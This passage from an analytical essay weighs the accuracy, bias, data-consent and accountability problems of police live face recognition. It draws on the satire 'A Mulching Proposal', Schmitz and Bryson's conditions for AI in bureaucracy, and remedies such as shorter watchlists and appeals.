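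With enough accuracy, false alerts would be rare even on this scale. At the rail trial's rate of about 1 in 500,000, 20 million scans would produce only 40 false alerts. A single false match is too little evidence to estimate the rate closely. The true rate could easily be five times as high, but that would still mean only about 200 false alerts. Greater accuracy would not reduce the tracking. A police force that kept the scans would have 20 million records of where people had been, and fewer errors would make those records more useful for following a protester or a journalist.

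The expansion would also have benefits. At Croydon's rate, 20 million scans would lead to about 7,400 arrests, though the rate would probably fall once officers had caught the people who were easiest to find. Some residents would accept a lot of scanning for that many arrests. They would be weighing the arrests against a loss of anonymity, and the false positive rate would have little effect on their decision.

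The strongest reason for making the software more accurate is that it misidentifies some groups more often than others. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of a crowd of one million, and its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000 while everyone else's is 1 in 10,000. The cameras would produce 100 false alerts about that group and 90 about the other 900,000 people. Equalising the rates at 1 in 10,000 would cut the smaller group's false alerts from 100 to 10. Someone who opposes street scanning altogether can still want this repair while the scanning continues.

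### Fairer software needs more faces

To make face recognition work equally well for everyone, developers need photographs of people their data underrepresents. Suppose a balanced test needs 1,000 photographs from each of two groups, and developers can find 100,000 photographs of one group and 10,000 of the other. They will use 1% of the larger collection and 10% of the smaller, so people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to be in the test. Raji and colleagues had this problem when they built a test from celebrity photographs. An image of a Black celebrity in their source was twice as likely to be included as an image of a white one.

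After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to supply more varied data with Diversity in Faces. The company took photographs from Flickr whose licences allowed reuse. The photographers had agreed to public use, but neither they nor the people in the pictures had agreed to face recognition. Raji and colleagues describe another case, in which a start-up made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for the faces of millions of citizens without asking them. The deal gave the start-up access to security cameras, financial systems, airports, railway and bus stations, and a national face database.

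The people who supply the data may benefit, since software trained on more faces like theirs is less likely to mistake them for someone else. How much they benefit depends on what the software is for. If it unlocks phones, they get a product that works. If the police use it to watch their neighbourhood, they get fewer false accusations and more effective surveillance. Developers could avoid part of the problem by asking for consent and paying people, which would cost more and take longer. But people who agree to have their photographs collected have not agreed to everything that customers later do with the software, especially what they do to other people.

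### Checking alerts and restricting access

A police force can reduce the harm from false alerts by having an officer look at each one before anyone approaches the person. If officers reject 80 of 100 false alerts, they stop 20 innocent people instead of 100. But an officer who is free to ignore an alert can also ignore a correct one. This discretion softens a harsh rule, but it also makes a person's treatment depend on which officer they meet. If two men are wanted for the same unpaid fine, one officer may let the first go because he has a small child with him, while another officer arrests the second.

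The force could limit this by letting the officer decide only whether the two photographs show the same person. She could then correct the software's mistakes, while decisions about mercy would stay with the people who write the rules. This would work only if officers compared the photographs carefully. Schmitz and Bryson note that many users of AI, including some officials, tend to trust its output indiscriminately, and they cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control. An officer with two seconds to check each alert would be in that position, because she would add little protection and her superiors could still blame her for a wrongful arrest.

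Measures against misuse can make a system harder to inspect and less useful to people with good reasons to use it. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its publicly available service. Kairos, another supplier, put its service behind an expensive paywall after an audit covered it. Raji and colleagues approve of stopping developers from using a flawed product, but point out that business customers might still be using it when auditors can no longer test it easily or cheaply.

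Deleting data involves a similar compromise. If the police erase every face that does not match the watchlist, nobody can later use the scans to trace where a protester went, or to find a child who was reported missing an hour after she passed the camera. Deletion also makes it harder to find out how many wanted people the software missed, although the police can measure that by adding consenting volunteers to the list, having them walk past the cameras, and counting how many the software recognises.

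### A fair and accountable way to do something monstrous

Correcting a system's errors can also make its purpose look more respectable than it is. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this point through satire, in the form of a research paper. In it, an imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, wants to turn old people into food. Its algorithm identifies people who appear to be over 60 and have few social connections, and drones collect them. Researchers offer to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

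They begin with an audit, which finds that the algorithm selects white men far more often than anyone else. The engineers respond by adding photographs and data from 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. The satire includes mock results for 30 groups, some of which are below ("men" and "women" exclude transgender people, whom the mock results list separately):

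| Share selected for mulching | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African American women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| African American transgender men | 2.3% | 53.2% |
| Lowest rate in any group | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Highest rate in any group | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Simple average of the 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The system is now much fairer by the standard the researchers chose, because the rates for different groups are closer together. But the rate has not fallen for any group, and the average is more than five times as high as before. Many measures of fairness compare groups only with each other, so a developer can satisfy them by treating everyone equally badly.

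For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to say whether the selection was correct, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator. The family then has 30 days to appeal. If it wins, the company offers another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm used, including how many birthday cards the person received. All these procedures assume that the company may do this to people it has classified correctly.

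Near the end of their paper, Keyes and colleagues themselves object that their imaginary researchers treat the moral problem as a matter of data and deployment, when the real problem is "that they're making people into sausage". They add that researchers who improve such a system give it scientific approval.

Defenders of fairness research could reply that no serious researcher would approve this system, and that an appeal lasting ten seconds is a parody of accountability. If accountability means that an institution must answer to the people it affects, they must be able to challenge the system's purpose as well as their own classification. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts the satire's main point that an audit limited to errors cannot supply this kind of accountability. The satire does not show that audits are harmful in general. When people disagree about a system's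 purpose, as they do about street cameras, an audit can still prevent wrongful arrests while they argue.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that shares two authors with the original, satirizes pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make AI reflect the values of different groups instead of a single standard. Its imaginary product learns whom each of 32 communities would most like to mulch and selects people accordingly. A satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill".

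The sequel bears on the proposal to let the public choose a system's objective, which is meant to prevent effectiveness harm by keeping the system from pursuing the wrong objective. A majority can choose a monstrous objective, and software that represents the majority faithfully will then pursue it. Public choice therefore needs limits on what a majority may do to other people, which is the purpose of constitutional rights. Hong and colleagues object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem, though they say in a note that they don't consider all alignment work evil.

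### Does transparency itself deepen rationalization?

*A Mulching Proposal* criticizes fairness, accountability and transparency as insufficient. Mökander and Schroeder go further and argue that pursuing them can intensify the impersonal, calculating form of government that Weber described. Auditing street cameras offers some support for this argument, because the police or an auditor would have to record the apparent race, sex and age of the people the cameras flag in order to compare error rates between groups. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that testing for fairness between groups reduces each person's experience to a category.

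Schmitz and Bryson agree that AI continues Weber's rationalization, but they think this can be good. In their view, a bureaucracy in a democracy is legitimate only if people can trust it to carry out the laws their representatives have passed. Written rules, files and a clear hierarchy help because they let outsiders trace who decided what. Software that keeps complete, searchable records could make this easier.

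They want to avoid an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people attribute a decision to a machine. They argue that a machine cannot take responsibility because the threat of punishment does not reliably influence it. Officials value their freedom, time and rank, so the prospect of losing them affects how they behave. An engineer can make a program respond to penalties, but can also remove that response or erase the program's memory of the penalties. If a police force says that "the system" identified the wrong woman, nobody has taken responsibility for her arrest.

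Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

- Identifiable humans remain accountable for every decision that involves it, and the lines of accountability are clear and just.
- The people who work with it can verify that its outputs are correct and appropriate.
- It does not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to keep government and society stable in the long run.

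An official can meet the verification condition without understanding how a neural network works. If software marks the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can read both documents and check whether the software is right. An officer can likewise compare the face on the camera with the face on the watchlist. A prediction, such as the number of days a patient will need in rehabilitation, is harder to check because there may be nothing to compare it with at the time.

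Their argument reveals an ambiguity in Mökander and Schroeder's. A record of which officer searched for whom, and why, makes the police more visible to citizens. People could call that transparency, but they could also use the word for a record of where each face appeared. Only the record of faces adds to the state's knowledge of the people it governs. The record of searches does make police work more standardised, because officers have to give their reasons in a set form, but most people the police might search for would probably welcome that.

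There is also some evidence that more procedure does not always make the state more oppressive. Raji and colleagues cite studies of company taxation in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors examined how firms complied with the rules instead of looking only at the documents they submitted. The firms then complied better and felt less intimidated by the auditors. This evidence is only suggestive, since the studies covered companies rather than citizens.

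Mökander and Schroeder do not quite hold that idea, since they allow that more control can also help, and they too want public bodies to pursue democratically chosen aims consistently and transparently. Their claim is therefore right only in a narrower form, that controls can add to the harm affected people object to if they need more data about those people or force their cases into fewer categories. The broader claim that transparency itself deepens the problem is wrong.

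Schmitz and Bryson's argument is also weaker than it may look. They argue that agencies can use AI legitimately, but they do not test whether agencies do. They warn that digital systems are not guaranteed to keep proper records, and that many suppliers encourage people to trust their products as they would trust a person. They also accept that the state could use AI surveillance to enforce conformity among its own officials, and that a hostile government or an invader could quickly turn an efficient bureaucracy against the population. They recommend monitoring for this risk, and perhaps having testers play the hostile government to see how far they get.

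Legitimacy in their sense also does not address part of Mökander and Schroeder's complaint. Suppose that Parliament passed a law allowing cameras on every street, and that the police carried it out faithfully, with a named officer responsible for every search. People would still have lost the ability to walk through a city unrecognised. They would have to persuade Parliament to change the law to get it back, because better records would not restore it.

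### Remedies that reduce both harms

Some remedies reduce one kind of harm without worsening the other. Schmitz and Bryson argue that most public bodies are so far from their best possible performance that they can become more faithful to the law without becoming less stable. Many AI systems have similar room for improvement, because their owners use them more broadly than they need to.

Narrowing the purpose of a watchlist can reduce false alerts by shortening the list. NIST (2019) notes that larger collections of photographs tend to produce higher match scores, because they contain more people who look alike. Suppose the chance of mistaking a passer-by for any particular person on the list is 1 in 10 million. A list of 10,000 people would then trigger a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for a list of 1,000 people.

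Cutting the watchlist to a tenth of its length therefore reduces false alerts as much as making the algorithm ten times more accurate, from 1,000 per million scans to 100. It also means the police track fewer people, and it doesn't give them a reason to put up more cameras, as better accuracy might. But the police will stop looking for nine in ten of the people who were on the list, so they have to decide who is most important to find. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar choice by generally forbidding police to use live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

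Restricting face recognition to a narrow purpose helps only if the restriction lasts. Once the cameras are up, adding another category of offender to the watchlist takes almost no effort, and each addition may look reasonable. A legislature can make such additions harder by writing the permitted categories into law and requiring a new vote to extend them.

Appeals can also reduce both harms if they cover more than the software's mistakes. A woman stopped by police after a false alert needs to know that face recognition was the reason and have enough time to respond. The person who hears her appeal must have the authority to overrule the match. A man the software identified correctly also needs a way to argue that he should not have been on the watchlist. If the reviewer can remove him and report that the rule for listing people is too broad, the appeal addresses harm from a system that worked.

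Successful appeals would also reveal unequal errors without the police having to record the race of everyone who passes. In the example with unequal error rates, a group that made up a tenth of the crowd received 100 of the 190 false alerts. If even a fifth of the people affected appealed and chose to say which group they belonged to, the pattern would be obvious from about 38 cases. This would not work if hardly anyone appealed, as with private Medicare patients, or if people in one group were more afraid to complain than others.

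### The order of the questions

Accuracy can make a bad use easier to defend, so people should ask whether a system should do its job at all before asking how well it does it. Raji and colleagues also want an evaluation to begin with the ethics of the product's use. They think an audit of face recognition can justify delaying or stopping a deployment, but that a good result cannot by itself justify going ahead.

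It matters whether a city decides if it should use face recognition before or after it tries to fix the system's bias. This is partly because a city that has spent years and money removing bias will find it hard to conclude that it should never have built the system. Objections based on errors also weaken as the errors disappear. Campaigners who opposed street cameras only because the software misidentified Black people would have a much weaker case against a version that treated everyone alike.

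Citizens can first ask whether they would accept face recognition cameras that never made a mistake and found every wanted person who passed. If they would reject even those, no trial is needed. If they would accept them, the decision also depends on how well the real cameras work, since scanning 470,000 people may be worthwhile if it leads to 173 arrests and pointless if it leads to none. The police should then run a trial and measure false alerts, missed matches and additional arrests, and citizens should decide again using those figures.

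People could reasonably disagree about whether to allow face recognition cameras on London's railways even if they worked perfectly. Those who would allow them still have to explain why the police should keep paying for a system that scanned half a million faces without leading directly to an arrest. In Croydon, the arrests make the cameras easier to defend, but the public still needs to know how many innocent people officers stopped and whom the police put on the watchlist.
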